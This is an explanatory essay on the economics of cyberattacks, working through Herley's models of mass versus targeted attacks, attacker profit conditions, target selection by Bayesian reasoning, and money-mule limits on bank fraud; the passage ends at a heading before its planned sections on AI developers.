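# Estimating how much effort attackers will spend on a target: the economics of mass and targeted cyberattacks

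## What an estimate of attack effort is for

A cyberattack takes skilled work, tools and rented computers, and the attacker risks prison. Since the early 2000s, security economists have weighed these costs against what an attacker can hope to gain, in order to predict which computer systems attackers will target and how hard they will try. The prediction depends heavily on how much each additional victim adds to the cost. Sending identical copies of a fraudulent email costs nearly the same for a thousand people as for a million, while a break-in planned around one bank's staff and software has to be planned again for the next bank. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a study of how AI language models change criminals' costs, call these two approaches breadth and depth and note that attackers have almost never managed both at once.

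A defender's analyst starts with a target, such as a company, an agency or a single laboratory, and estimates which kinds of attack it will draw and how much effort each attacker will spend. The estimate guides what the defender buys. Prompt software updates and good backups may be enough for a firm that will face only mass attacks, but not for one that will face a dedicated team, a group of specialists who work on that one target for months or years.

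In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), Schechter and Smith made an early attempt to quantify attackers' effort. They write that an economist watching a fisherman would want to know how hard the fish are to catch and what buyers will pay for them. Schechter and Smith take up the same two questions from the position of the fish, which represent the potential targets. They criticized older threat models for describing who might attack and why without giving a figure for how much security would deter that attacker.

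### The traditional threat model

In the best-known of the older models, Alice protects something that Mallory wants. Mallory works through a list of possible attacks until one succeeds or the list runs out, so Alice is safe if and only if she blocks every attack on the list.

Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* describes this model in order to criticize it. Under the model, a single gap is fatal, so closing nine gaps out of ten is worth nothing. Alice also has no reason to treat software that records her typing as a bigger danger than a stranger looking over her shoulder, since she must stop both. She can never stop every attack, because new ones keep appearing. The model also wrongly predicts that people who leave gaps will regularly be harmed. Most people ignore most security advice, and most of them come to no regular harm.

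There are also far too few attackers for every user to have a Mallory. When Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was writing, about two billion people used the internet. Even two million attackers, about one for every three software developers in the world, would have a thousand users each. Herley's argument is stronger now that more people are online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates the number at 6.3 billion, so the same two million attackers would have more than three thousand users each.

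Hardly anyone defends the traditional model in its pure form, as Herley admits. Textbooks soften it with a rule that protection should be proportional to value, but this isn't much of an improvement because it gives Alice no way to choose which attack to leave unblocked. In the magazine version, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argues that most assets survive because nobody targets them, and that attackers predictably leave an asset alone when an attack would cost more than it brings in.

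The counting objection applies only to users as a population. Most users can't each have a determined attacker, but some can, and Herley calls the traditional model appropriate for high-assurance settings, where a failure would be very damaging. The count alone therefore can't show whether a particular bank or laboratory is one of the exceptions. To find out, the analyst has to examine the attacker's costs and gains.

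### The attacker's profit condition

Those accounts use expected value, the average result of a gamble over many repetitions. Suppose an attack costs $50 per attempt, works once in twenty attempts on average, and brings in $600 when it works. A criminal who mentions only the successful attempt can report a $550 profit, but twenty attempts cost $1,000 and bring in an average of $600. The expected revenue is therefore $30 per attempt, which is $20 less than the cost.

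Herley writes the condition for a worthwhile attack as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain and C is the cost. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) has a version for a single target, p·V − C > 0, where p is the probability of success and V is the value of the prize. Because p depends on what both sides spend, a defender can make a profitable attack unprofitable by spending more.

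The average in this condition has to include failed attacks. Leaving them out is the usual mistake, and it makes attacks look more profitable than they are. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a dog's name in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Some people do use their dog's name as a password, so knowing the name will open an occasional bank account. The method seems to work if we count only those successes, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would return.

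The other common omission is the cost of turning access into money. A stolen bank password is not enough to get cash, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. The thief therefore needs a "money mule", who receives the reversible transfer and forwards the money irreversibly. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this business more than the supply of passwords does. Other stolen goods brought in little money. Criminals could buy control of infected home computers for about $100 to $180 per thousand, and a network of infected machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

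Those prices are old and come from attacks on consumers. Extortion from organisations has since turned out to pay much better than Herley's survey suggests. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, figured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), and the median payment was $139,875. But 69% of victims paid nothing, so if every payer had paid the median, the average take would have been about $43,000 per victim. The true average is probably higher, because a few very large ransoms would pull it up. The estimate also leaves out failed break-ins and the attackers' costs.

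Schechter and Smith add two further items to the bill. A thief may go to prison, so they subtract the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment, expressed in dollars. A thief may also lose the tool. Their thief relies on an exploit, a working method for using a flaw in some widely installed piece of software, and each use carries a risk that defenders will notice the method and repair the flaw. With an endless supply of equally attractive victims, the exploit is worth

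(expected loot per theft − expected punishment per theft) ÷ (probability that one use exposes the exploit).

If the average theft brings in $15,000 and carries an expected punishment of $5,000, and one use in ten exposes the exploit, the exploit is worth $100,000 to the thief. If defenders double their rate of detection to one in five, its value falls to $50,000. Schechter and Smith conclude that a company may hold assets worth far less than the cost of developing an exploit and still not be safe, because the thief weighs that cost against what can be stolen from all the organisations that run the same software.

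### The terms of the sum

The thief must pay to develop the exploit before attacking the first target, so this is a fixed cost. The marginal cost is the extra cost of attacking one more target. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) calculates the attacker's income by multiplying reach, yield and extractable value. Reach is the number of targets attacked, yield is the share of those targets from which the attacker gains something, and extractable value is what the attacker can gain from a successful attack.

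In one of Herley's examples, a spam campaign for pharmaceuticals reached 350 million addresses and made 28 sales, a yield of about 8 in 100 million. At roughly $100 a sale, the campaign took in $2,800, so it could make a profit only if the whole operation cost less than a thousandth of a cent per message.

Write N for reach, Y for yield, V for average extractable value, K for fixed cost and m for marginal cost. If m stays the same from one target to the next, the attacker makes a profit when N·Y·V is greater than K + N·m. Dividing by N gives the condition for each target:

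Y·V > K/N + m.

The term K/N is the fixed cost per target. A $100,000 tool adds ten cents to the cost of each attack if it reaches a million targets, but if it reaches only one, that target has to be worth the whole $100,000. Carlini and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain why criminals tend to leave rarely used software alone. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper.

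Attack effort depends on the value an attacker can extract, which is not the same as the victim's loss. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* assumes for simplicity that the two are equal, but this will mislead an analyst who starts from the defender's own estimate of damage. The owner of an infected computer might pay a technician a good deal to clean it, while the criminal who sold access to it got less than twenty cents.

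### Attackers who want money and attackers who do not

All of this assumes that the attacker wants money, but many attackers have other motives. Carlini and colleagues list curiosity, ideology, disrupting a service, stealing trade secrets, and national security. They attribute the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, to curiosity. In an ideological attack in 1996, hackers changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Because motives vary, Herley begins by dividing attacks into financial and non-financial ones.

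The profit condition restricts financial attackers much more than others. A criminal business that loses money on the average attack has to stop, but someone who acts from anger or conviction, or on a government's orders, can lose money every time and continue as long as somebody covers the losses. Non-financial attackers also skip the expensive last step of turning access into money, since many of them only want to get in. Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours taking over a Twitter and an iTunes account and wiped several devices. The attack was almost useless as a way to make money, but it worked as a way to hurt or impress someone.

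Even so, these attackers have limited staff and time, and hours spent on one target can't be spent on another. These limits help an analyst estimate their effort, but for states, the best-funded of these attackers, the analyst needs to replace the profit condition, not just loosen it.

Attackers' motives vary widely by industry. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that 88% of all breaches in Verizon's 2026 data had a financial motive and 13% were espionage. These shares can add up to more than 100% because one breach may have several motives. Among small and medium-sized businesses, Verizon found financial motives in every case. In the information sector, which includes software publishers and telecommunications companies, 84% of breaches had a financial motive and 16% were espionage. At utilities, espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches and money in 36%.

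An analyst can use these shares as a first guess at who will attack, but not at how hard they will try, because a year-long operation against a power company and an opportunistic break-in at a shop each count as one breach. The espionage shares are probably too low, since spies try to stay unnoticed and undiscovered breaches never enter the data. Verizon warns that reporting rules differ between industries.

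### The order of the estimate

A frontier AI developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Attackers might target its model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to develop it. Development costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

To get from the profit condition to an estimate for such a company, the analyst takes these steps:

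1. Sort attacks by how their cost grows with reach.
2. Work out whether attackers can recognise the target as one worth attacking.
3. Work out how much effort the target justifies, given what an attacker could extract from it.
4. Divide the attacker's effort among this target and the others that compete for it.
5. Adjust the model for a state that does not need a profit.
6. Check the models against records of real attacks.
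7. Recalculate the costs for attacks in which AI does the work on each target, since the counting objection assumes that attackers' hours are scarce.
8. Estimate the effort aimed at frontier AI developers.
9. Compare that estimate with the attacks on AI developers that have come to light.

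## Sort attacks by how their cost grows

Herley's 2010 paper sorts attacks by what happens to the bill when the attacker doubles the number of targets. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets, an attack is scalable when

C(2N) < 2·C(N).

An attack is non-scalable, or targeted, when its cost grows in proportion to its reach, so that C(2N) = 2·C(N). Phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords, is the standard example of a scalable attack.

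The reward is N·Y·V for both kinds of attack, so it doubles when reach doubles, as long as yield and average value stay the same. The targeted attacker's profit then also doubles, while the mass attacker's more than doubles. Mass attackers therefore have good reason to attack everyone they can, as often as they can, while targeted attackers have to choose which targets to attack.

Spam, self-spreading worms and web pages that infect visitors' browsers are scalable attacks. An attack is non-scalable if it takes fresh work on each target. Herley's examples include finding out where someone went to high school to answer a security question, and spying on a screen from nearby, which requires the attacker to travel to every victim. Most types of attack are non-scalable, although most of the attacks people notice are scalable.

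### Matching the mass attacker's income

Suppose that a mass attacker and a targeted attacker spend the same amount. Write Nₛ, Yₛ and Vₛ for the reach, yield and average extractable value of the scalable attack, and Nₜ, Yₜ and Vₜ for those of the targeted one. To earn at least as much, the targeted attacker needs

Nₜ·Yₜ·Vₜ ≥ Nₛ·Yₛ·Vₛ,

which rearranges to

(Yₜ/Yₛ) · (Vₜ/Vₛ) ≥ Nₛ/Nₜ.

A targeted attack reaches fewer people than a mass attack, so it has to make up the difference through a higher yield, more valuable victims, or both. If the mass attack reaches 10,000 times as many people and the targeted attack's victims are worth 1,000 times as much, the targeted attack's yield has to be at least ten times the mass attack's.

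This condition is stricter than the profit condition. A targeted attack that fails it may still make money, but the attacker would have earned more by spending the same amount on spam. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report of Herley's talk on the paper, quotes his conclusion that such an attacker should change tactics. That assumes the attacker can switch, but someone who is good at deceiving bank employees may not know how to run a spam network.

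The pharmaceutical spam campaign sent 350 million emails and made $2,800 in sales. Herley assumes that it broke even, so it also cost $2,800. At one hour per target and the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a targeted attacker could reach 386 people for the same money. The mass attacker's reach is about 907,000 times greater. If the campaign made a profit, it cost less than $2,800, and the targeted attacker could afford even fewer hours.

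Personal attention does raise the yield. The 4.5-fold rise that Herley uses comes from *Social Phishing*, a 2005 experiment in which Jagatic and colleagues sent Indiana University students a message that led to an imitation login page. 16% of students entered their real username and password when the message seemed to come from a stranger with a university address, and 72% did when it seemed to come from a friend.

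A factor of 4.5 barely narrows a gap of 907,000. The targeted attacker would still be short by a factor of about 200,000, and would have to take about $20 million from each victim where the spammer took $100. A bigger effect of personal attention wouldn't help much either. The strangers' messages in the experiment were probably more convincing than ordinary phishing because of the university address. The researchers cite a survey in which only 3% of people admitted giving information to phishers. They warn against comparing the survey directly with the experiment, but even a rise from 3% to 72% would be only 24-fold.

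This calculation is weak, however, because it takes a ratio measured on students who gave away passwords and applies it to a spam yield of 8 in 100 million. If an hour of work raised the yield to 72%, rather than to 4.5 times the spammer's yield, the 386 attempts would produce about 278 victims. At $100 each, they would bring in $27,800, ten times what the spam earned. The targeted attacker needs a yield of only 7.25% to match the spam's earnings. Herley accepts that this is possible when mass yields are very low.

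A slightly higher mass yield can make it impossible for a targeted attacker to compete on yield alone. Spam that posed as greeting cards to infect computers had a yield of about 4 in a million. With the same gap in reach and equally valuable victims, a targeted attacker would need a yield of over 300% to match it, which is impossible. The spam example is good evidence that a higher yield alone can hardly make up for a smaller reach, but an analyst should check the mass yield before applying the factor of 4.5 to other attacks.

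### How much personalisation a mass attack can afford

A mass attacker profits from personalising messages only if the extra cost per message is less than the extra income, (Y′ − Y)·V, where Y′ is the yield after personalisation. In the spam campaign, Y was 8 sales per 100 million messages, so a 4.5-fold rise would add 28 sales. At $100 a sale, the extra income is $0.000028 per message, which buys 14 milliseconds of someone's time at the minimum wage. Herley concludes that a scalable attack has to be entirely automatic.

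Attackers can justify spending much more on personalisation where yields start higher. If a student's password had been worth one dollar to a criminal, the rise from 16% to 72% would have justified spending up to 56 cents per message, 20,000 times as much as in the spam campaign. The actual cost would have been far lower. *Social Phishing* describes collecting tens of thousands of friendships from social network sites with simple, freely available software, so even in 2005 some personalisation needed no work on each target. Herley's arithmetic rules out personalisation by hand in low-yield spam, but it has little bearing on personalisation by machine, which AI has since made far more capable.

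### Why targeted attackers need valuable victims

Mass attacks also lower the price of whatever they steal. When many criminals take over computers or steal bank passwords by the million, they supply more than buyers and money mules can handle. Herley compares this to the history of mass production, in which goods become commodities and the cheapest producer wins. The evidence is only suggestive. The price of infected computers seemed to be falling, and phishers seemed to be stealing more passwords than anyone could use.

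If the value of a stolen account falls from $100 to $10, a mass attacker can respond by sending ten times as many messages at little extra cost. A targeted attacker who spends $7.25 on every attempt now needs a yield of 72.5% to break even, up from 7.25%. Herley therefore thinks it makes no sense for targeted attackers to go after the same goods as mass attackers, even if they are better at it. Ransom is probably less exposed to such a price drop, because the criminal sells the files back to the victim who needs them rather than in a crowded market.

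To escape the competition, a targeted attacker has to find victims who are worth far more than average. Value must be concentrated in a few targets, because choosing carefully gains nothing if everyone is worth the same. It must also be visible, because an attacker who can't tell which targets are valuable can only pick at random and collect the average.

Many things are concentrated in this way. Herley mentions a rule of thumb that in a field of N scientists, the √N most productive write half of the papers. If the value an attacker could extract from 10,000 people followed that rule and averaged $100 per person, the top 100 people would average $5,000 each. An attacker who could identify them would earn 50 times the overall average per success, a much bigger gain than the factor of 4.5 from a better message.

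The same concentration protects everyone else. Herley writes that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. The share depends heavily on the distribution, and would be about 10% under a power law in which the richest fifth own four-fifths of everything. Either way, the great majority have below-average wealth, and a targeted attacker who spends time on them gives up the advantage that makes the attack worthwhile. This doesn't protect an organisation that everyone knows to be valuable. For less obvious targets, much depends on how hard it is for attackers to recognise which ones are valuable.

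### Attacks that combine mass and manual work

Some attacks are scalable only at first. The "Nigerian prince" email offers easy money to millions of strangers, but once somebody replies, a person has to keep up the deception, often through a long correspondence. Suppose a scammer pays $500 to send ten million messages and gets 100 replies, each of which takes 20 hours of work at $7.25 an hour. That work costs $14,500, bringing the total to $15,000. Sending another ten million messages might add only $50, but handling another 100 replies would add $14,500. Doubling the reach therefore nearly doubles the total cost, to $29,550.

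It is better to estimate reach separately for each stage of this operation, with ten million people for the email and 100 for the correspondence. An analyst who labelled the whole operation targeted would greatly overestimate the effort spent on the ordinary recipient, who gets one automatic email. The email also helps the scammer select targets, since only people who reply get any manual attention. Theft from bank accounts has a similar structure, because the need for money mules grows with the number of accounts.

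An attack through a supplier runs in the opposite order, with the manual work first. The attacker breaks into one company and uses that access to reach all of its many customers. Suppose breaking into the supplier costs $2 million and breaking into each customer directly costs $20,000. If both routes are equally likely to work, the supplier is cheaper for an attacker who wants more than 100 customers. If the supplier doubles the cost of breaking in, the threshold rises to 200.

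*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind for AI systems in finance that share a component. The shared component tends to be the best-defended part, and attackers who target it risk identification, police attention and retaliation. For attackers who care about cost, it becomes the best target only when enough systems depend on it.

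A supplier that estimates attack effort from its own assets alone will guess too low, because to an attacker it is worth as much as all its customers combined. The customers' estimates change too, because a small firm that would never justify a $20,000 break-in can still lose its data when somebody breaks into its software supplier. If the last stage, extracting money, takes manual work on each customer, the attacker will probably work through the richest ones and leave many of the others alone.

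### The Karlsruhe definition

*Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) studies a clear case of the supplier problem. A certificate authority vouches for the owners of encryption keys by signing their keys with its own secret key. An attacker who steals the secret key of an authority that everybody trusts can impersonate anyone to anyone. The alternative is a web of trust, where participants vouch for people they have met. The largest connected group in one such web had 39,796 keys in 2009, and its most trusted key had signatures from 965 others. Stealing that key would directly affect about 2.4% of the group.

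The three authors, cryptographers in Karlsruhe, think that Herley's division into two classes is too coarse. They define scalability as a function, S(a), which gives the number of inputs that an attacker can learn or change after using an "oracle" a times. An input might be a vote or a piece of a secret. The oracle is an imaginary device that breaks one security assumption at each use, for instance by working out a secret key or stealing a file from a server. If there are I inputs in total, possible curves include:

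- S(1) = I: one use affects every input, as with the certificate authority.
- S(a) = a/2: every second use affects one more input.
- S(a) = 0 for a < 5 and I from then on: four uses achieve nothing and the fifth affects everything.

An analyst can add money to the definition. Suppose each use of the oracle costs $10,000. On the first curve, the attacker pays $10,000 to attack one input or all of them, and on the second, $20,000 for each input. On the third, the attacker must spend $50,000 to succeed on any input but then succeeds on all of them, so an attacker with a budget of $40,000 has no reason to start. Herley's two classes don't account for a threshold like this, which matters for predicting effort because attackers will tend either to commit the full amount or to stay away.

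A well-known method of splitting a secret among servers has this threshold. If any five of ten servers can reconstruct the secret, a thief who robs four learns nothing about it. Hetzel and colleagues compare this method with cutting the secret into five pieces and storing each piece on two servers. A thief who robs five of those ten servers learns nearly four of the five pieces on average.

The result is different for an attacker who wants to damage the secret. With the threshold method, altering the data on a single server has a 50% chance of corrupting the whole secret, while with the cut-up secret it can corrupt only one piece. Spying and tampering also scale differently in one voting scheme, where a single use of the oracle reveals everyone's vote but changing votes takes one use per vote. An analyst may therefore need separate cost curves for attackers who want to steal from a system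 and those who want to sabotage it.

Hetzel and colleagues' definition counts every affected input equally and excludes easier attacks that need no oracle. They also don't estimate what each use of the oracle would cost, so the curve is useful for estimating attack effort only after someone has added those costs.

### Fixed cost plus marginal cost

Attacks scale in so many ways that a reader may reasonably doubt whether the line between mass and targeted attacks means much. Other security researchers already treat the distinction as a matter of degree. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017), which compares ways of logging in to websites, ranks guessing passwords as the most scalable attack, stealing them with malware as less scalable, and stealing physical devices as the least.

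The objection is right, and it is easy to accommodate. With K and m again standing for fixed and marginal cost, the cost of attacking N targets is

C(N) = K + N·m.

By Herley's 2010 test, every attack with any fixed cost at all is scalable, since doubling N never doubles K. A burglar who buys one crowbar would qualify. Herley's later version avoids this by asking that the cost of 2N targets be much less than twice the cost of N, but it doesn't say how much less. It is more informative to calculate the ratio C(2N)/C(N), which is close to 1 for a purely mass attack and close to 2 for a purely targeted one. Here it is for four attacks that each need a $100,000 tool:

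| Marginal cost per target | Cost of 1,000 targets | Cost of 2,000 targets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $100,001 | $100,002 | 1.00 |
| $7.25 | $107,250 | $114,500 | 1.07 |
| $1,000 | $1,100,000 | $2,100,000 | 1.91 |
| $50,000 | $50,100,000 | $100,100,000 | 2.00 |

The ratio also depends on the number of targets. With 1,000 targets, an hour of minimum-wage work on each adds little to the total cost, because the tool accounts for most of it. With a million targets, nearly all of the cost is labor, and the ratio for the same attack is 1.99. The fixed cost equals the total marginal cost when N = K/m, which for this attack is about 13,800 targets.

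For a single target, the marginal cost m matters more than the fixed cost K. Under the profit condition Y·V > K/N + m, reaching more targets can shrink K/N almost to nothing, but it can't reduce m. No attacker who needs a profit will spend $50,000 of work on each target to gain an average of $10,000, however many targets share the tool. When m is close to zero, almost any target is worth including, so every organisation should expect such attacks whatever it owns. Carlini and colleagues' simple model multiplies profit per victim by the number of victims and subtracts only the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. It has no separate term for m, so an analyst who applies it to a targeted attack has to subtract the cost of the work on each victim from the profit per victim first.

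Some costs fall between fixed and marginal because a few targets share them. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies attackers who pose as many users at once on services that check phone numbers. Sixty honest users would pay $8.74 in total to pass the check. One attacker with sixty false identities pays $5.38 by buying 12 SIM cards and using each for several accounts. A one-cent rise in the price of SIM cards would add just 12 cents to the attacker's cost. If the service allows only three accounts per number, the attacker pays the full $8.74, while honest users pay no more than before.

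Defenders can therefore make an attack less scalable by stopping attackers from sharing costs among targets. Herley's two other examples are a small charge for every email, which would hurt spammers far more than ordinary senders, and software that arranges its memory differently on each computer, so an exploit that works on one machine may fail on the next.

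## Work out whether attackers can recognise the target

A targeted attacker has to pick out valuable victims before doing any of the expensive work. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) treats this as a classification problem, like a doctor deciding which patients need surgery. A target is viable if the attack would succeed and bring in more than it costs. An attack on any other target is a false positive, which the attacker pays for and gets nothing from.

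Suppose an attack costs $1,000 per target and brings in $20,000 when it works, so that the attacker breaks even with one success in 20 attempts. If more than 5% of companies were viable targets, the attacker could pick names from a directory at random and still make money. If only 1 in 10,000 were viable, random attacks would cost $10 million for every $20,000 they brought in. The attacker would then need evidence, such as a company's industry or the software it runs, to tell which companies are worth attacking.

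### How the odds change with density

Write d for density and L for the number of times more common the evidence is among viable targets than among the rest. By Bayes' theorem, a target that fits the evidence is viable with probability

P = d·L ÷ (d·L + 1 − d).

Suppose that 10,000 of a million people, or 1 in 100, are viable, and that all 10,000 show certain features. Suppose also that 1 in 891 of the other 990,000 people, or about 1,111, show the same features. Of the 11,111 people who show the features and so look promising, 90% are viable. If the density of viable people is instead 1 in 100,000, only 10 of the million are viable. With equally reliable features, about 1,122 of the others also look promising. The chance that a promising person is viable falls to 10 in 1,132, or about 0.9%.

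Herley gives 0.09% for the same case because he uses the shortcut P ≈ d·L, which makes the probability proportional to density, so a thousandfold drop in density turns 90% into 0.09%. The shortcut works when almost everyone who looks promising is a false positive, because the viable people then add little to the total number who look promising. At the starting density, nine in ten of the promising people are viable, so the shortcut fails. It gives an L of 90 when the true figure is 891, and an L of 90 would give only a 48% chance at a density of 1 in 100.

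The tenfold difference can change a prediction. An attacker who needs one success in 200 attempts to make money would go ahead at 0.9% but not at 0.09%. Both figures support Herley's main point that evidence can be nearly conclusive at one density and almost useless at another.

An analyst can also work backwards from T, the lowest success rate the attacker can accept, to the evidence the attacker needs. The shortcut gives L ≥ T/d. If the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts and the density is 1 in 10,000, the features have to be at least 500 times as common among viable targets as among the others. The full formula gives 526. If a population of a million contains 100 viable targets and half of those show the features, the attacker will succeed 50 times and can tolerate 950 failures, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the non-viable targets may show them.

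### The condition on the ROC curve

Attackers can choose how strict to be. They might give every target a score and attack only those above some cut-off. A lower cut-off takes in more of the viable targets but also more of the others. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting tp, the share of viable targets that the attacker attacks, against fp, the share of non-viable ones. When density is low, the attacker reaches the required success rate only if

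tp/fp ≥ T/d.

On the graph, these are the points on or to the left of a line through the origin with slope T/d. As density falls, the line gets steeper and the attacker has to move towards the bottom left corner, where there are few false positives but also few viable targets.

A ratio of 500 is very hard to reach. Herley cites data in which mammograms have a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 6.5%, a ratio of about 14.5. For decisions to remove an appendix, the ratio was 7.8. Doctors could raise these ratios with a stricter cut-off, but they would miss more sick patients.

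To generalise, Herley assumes that the scores of viable and non-viable targets follow two overlapping bell curves. If the score ranks a random viable target above a random non-viable one 90% of the time, an attacker who needs a ratio of 526 can attack at most about 1% of the viable targets without losing money. That share rises to 12% if the score ranks such a pair correctly 95% of the time, and to 59% if it does so 99% of the time.

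An attacker who wants the largest profit has to be stricter still, and stop when the next target on the list would only just repay its attack on average. If C is the cost of an attack and G the net gain from a success, this happens where the slope of the ROC curve is

((1 − d)/d) · (C/G).

Here are Herley's results for a 95% score and a net gain of 20 times the cost, with the number of victims worked out for a population of a million:

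| Density | Share of viable targets attacked | Viable targets attacked per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68.3% | 6,830 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.1% | 301 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.61% | 0.06 |

The first tenfold drop in the density of viable targets cuts the number of victims by a factor of 23, and the last by a factor of more than 100. The exact figures depend on the bell curves, which Herley chose for convenience. But with any ROC curve of the usual shape, an attacker who maximises profit never attacks a larger share of the viable targets when density falls.

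People are also safer when their weaknesses differ. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker would go after 34% of viable targets if a single attack worked on all of them, but only 2% if each of twenty attacks worked on a different twentieth of them.

### Where attackers get their evidence

To learn which features matter, an attacker needs examples of viable targets. Herley thinks a 99% score might take hundreds of them. Examples are hardest to find where viable targets are rarest, which is also where the attacker most needs a good score.

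Attackers choose targets by what they can see. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) analysed sales on a criminal market for stolen user profiles, which buyers use to impersonate the victims. The victim's operating system accounted for about 17% of the variation in sales, and a profile with few resources could still attract buyers if it came from a recent system. This is consistent with buyers wanting any target their attack will work on, rather than particular people.

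Attackers can also test targets with little effort before starting the more laborious work. Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* examines attempts to exploit 333 software flaws in 2006 and 2007. When a flaw became public immediately, attackers tried it on slightly more firms, but the volume of attempts fell by about 3.6%. Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attackers quickly check many firms and drop those that already have defences. The effect is small and they did not observe the attackers' reasoning, but quick checks of this kind would weaken the protection that comes from viable targets being rare. If 1 in 10,000 targets is viable, a scan that rules out 99% of the non-viable ones and keeps all the viable ones raises that share to about 1 in 100 for the laborious stage.

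Long odds are a particular problem for attackers with little money. Herley imagines one with $10,000 who spends $20 per attack and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The money pays for 500 attempts, and there is about a 60% chance that all of them fail. This overstates the risk, because Herley gives every target the odds of the least promising one worth attacking. With his own 90% score, a density of 1 in 10,000 and a net gain of 1,000 times the cost, about 1 in 410 targets on the list is viable, and the chance of 500 failures is about 30%. Even so, a small criminal has reason to be choosier than a large organisation that can keep going after many failures.

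### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

On a website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, and Herley argues that the scammer names it because he wants most people to recognise the scam. Every reply takes hours of work, so people who reply and later back out are false positives that waste the scammer's time. The scammer can't observe gullibility directly, so the best approach is to send an email that only the most gullible will answer.

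Suppose the costs are the same as before, $500 for the emails and $145 for each correspondence. A believable email gets 1,000 replies, and ten of these people pay $3,000 each. The scammer takes in $30,000 but spends $145,500. An absurd email gets only 100 replies, and eight of these people pay. The scammer takes in $24,000 and spends $15,000, for a profit of $9,000. If people who back out take up only two hours each instead of 20, both emails make money, but the absurd one still earns more, about $21,000 against $13,700.

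The pattern fits Herley's explanation but is weak evidence for it, since scammers may copy one another's emails. A better test would be to send both kinds of email and compare the profits.

Defenders can exploit the same weakness by adding false positives. Herley suggests creating fake bank accounts just to waste attackers' time. In the earlier example with 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, adding 1,000 decoys with the right features would cut the success rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40, even though the decoys add only 0.1% to the population. Some volunteers already keep scammers busy with long, pointless conversations, and *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) considers using AI agents to do this.

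### Profit across a whole population

Mass attackers don't have to select targets because they attack everyone, but they have to make a profit on the average person. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* gives the example of an attack on people who use their dog's name as their banking password, with $100 in each account. Suppose 1% of people use such a password, a program can find the dog's name online for 1%, and it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, all three hold for one person in a million, and the average gain is a hundredth of a cent per person attacked.

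Competition reduces the average return further. If 100 criminals use the same method, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each makes a ten-thousandth of a cent per person. The percentages are invented and may not be independent, since people who post about their dog may be more likely to use its name as a password. But even if a hundred times as many people were vulnerable, each criminal would average only a hundredth of a cent per person.

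People with bad passwords therefore benefit from everyone who chose a good one. They lose this protection if too many others also choose bad passwords, or if the attack becomes cheap enough.

Florêncio and Herley make a similar argument about reused passwords, but it is less convincing today. They suppose that a criminal has 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords, that 1% of the owners use the same password at their bank, and that the criminal can work out the bank username for 1% of those. The criminal then has about a one in ten chance of getting into a single bank account. But many websites use an email address as the username, so the criminal doesn't have to work it out. On such a site, with the same 1% rate of reuse, the criminal would get into ten accounts.

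### Why wealth alone does not make a target viable

The richest people in the world are easy to identify, but Herley notes that attacking the Forbes 100 is not a sure way to get rich. The attacker also has to get the money out and keep it.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explain why it is hard to steal money from US bank accounts with only a password. Federal rules limit a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and many banks refund the whole loss. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, dishonest customers could send their own money to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks therefore have to be able to reverse transfers or prove who made them.

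This is why thieves need money mules. In one example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes back the $9,000 from the mule and refunds the victim. The thief gains $8,100 and the mule loses the same amount. The amount a thief can steal from even a rich victim is therefore limited by how much the mules can transfer, usually slightly less than $10,000 each.

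The prices of stolen bank logins also suggest that getting the money out is the hard part. Criminals asked for at most about 5% of the account balance, leaving the rest for whoever could empty the account, though Florêncio and Herley knew of no study that had observed an actual sale. They also cite an estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every one that money mules could handle. If so, thieves have to choose again among accounts they can already enter, and most of these will not be viable.

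The argument applies to personal bank accounts in the US around 2011. The $50 limit did not cover small businesses, although banks often recovered much of the businesses' money too. Thieves stole $2 million from one company, and its bank reversed $1.8 million of that. Ransom is a greater exception because the victims send the money themselves, so the criminal needs no mule. An organisation can be a poor target for bank fraud and a good one for extortion, so the analyst should estimate its viability separately for each way of making money from it.

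### Famous targets

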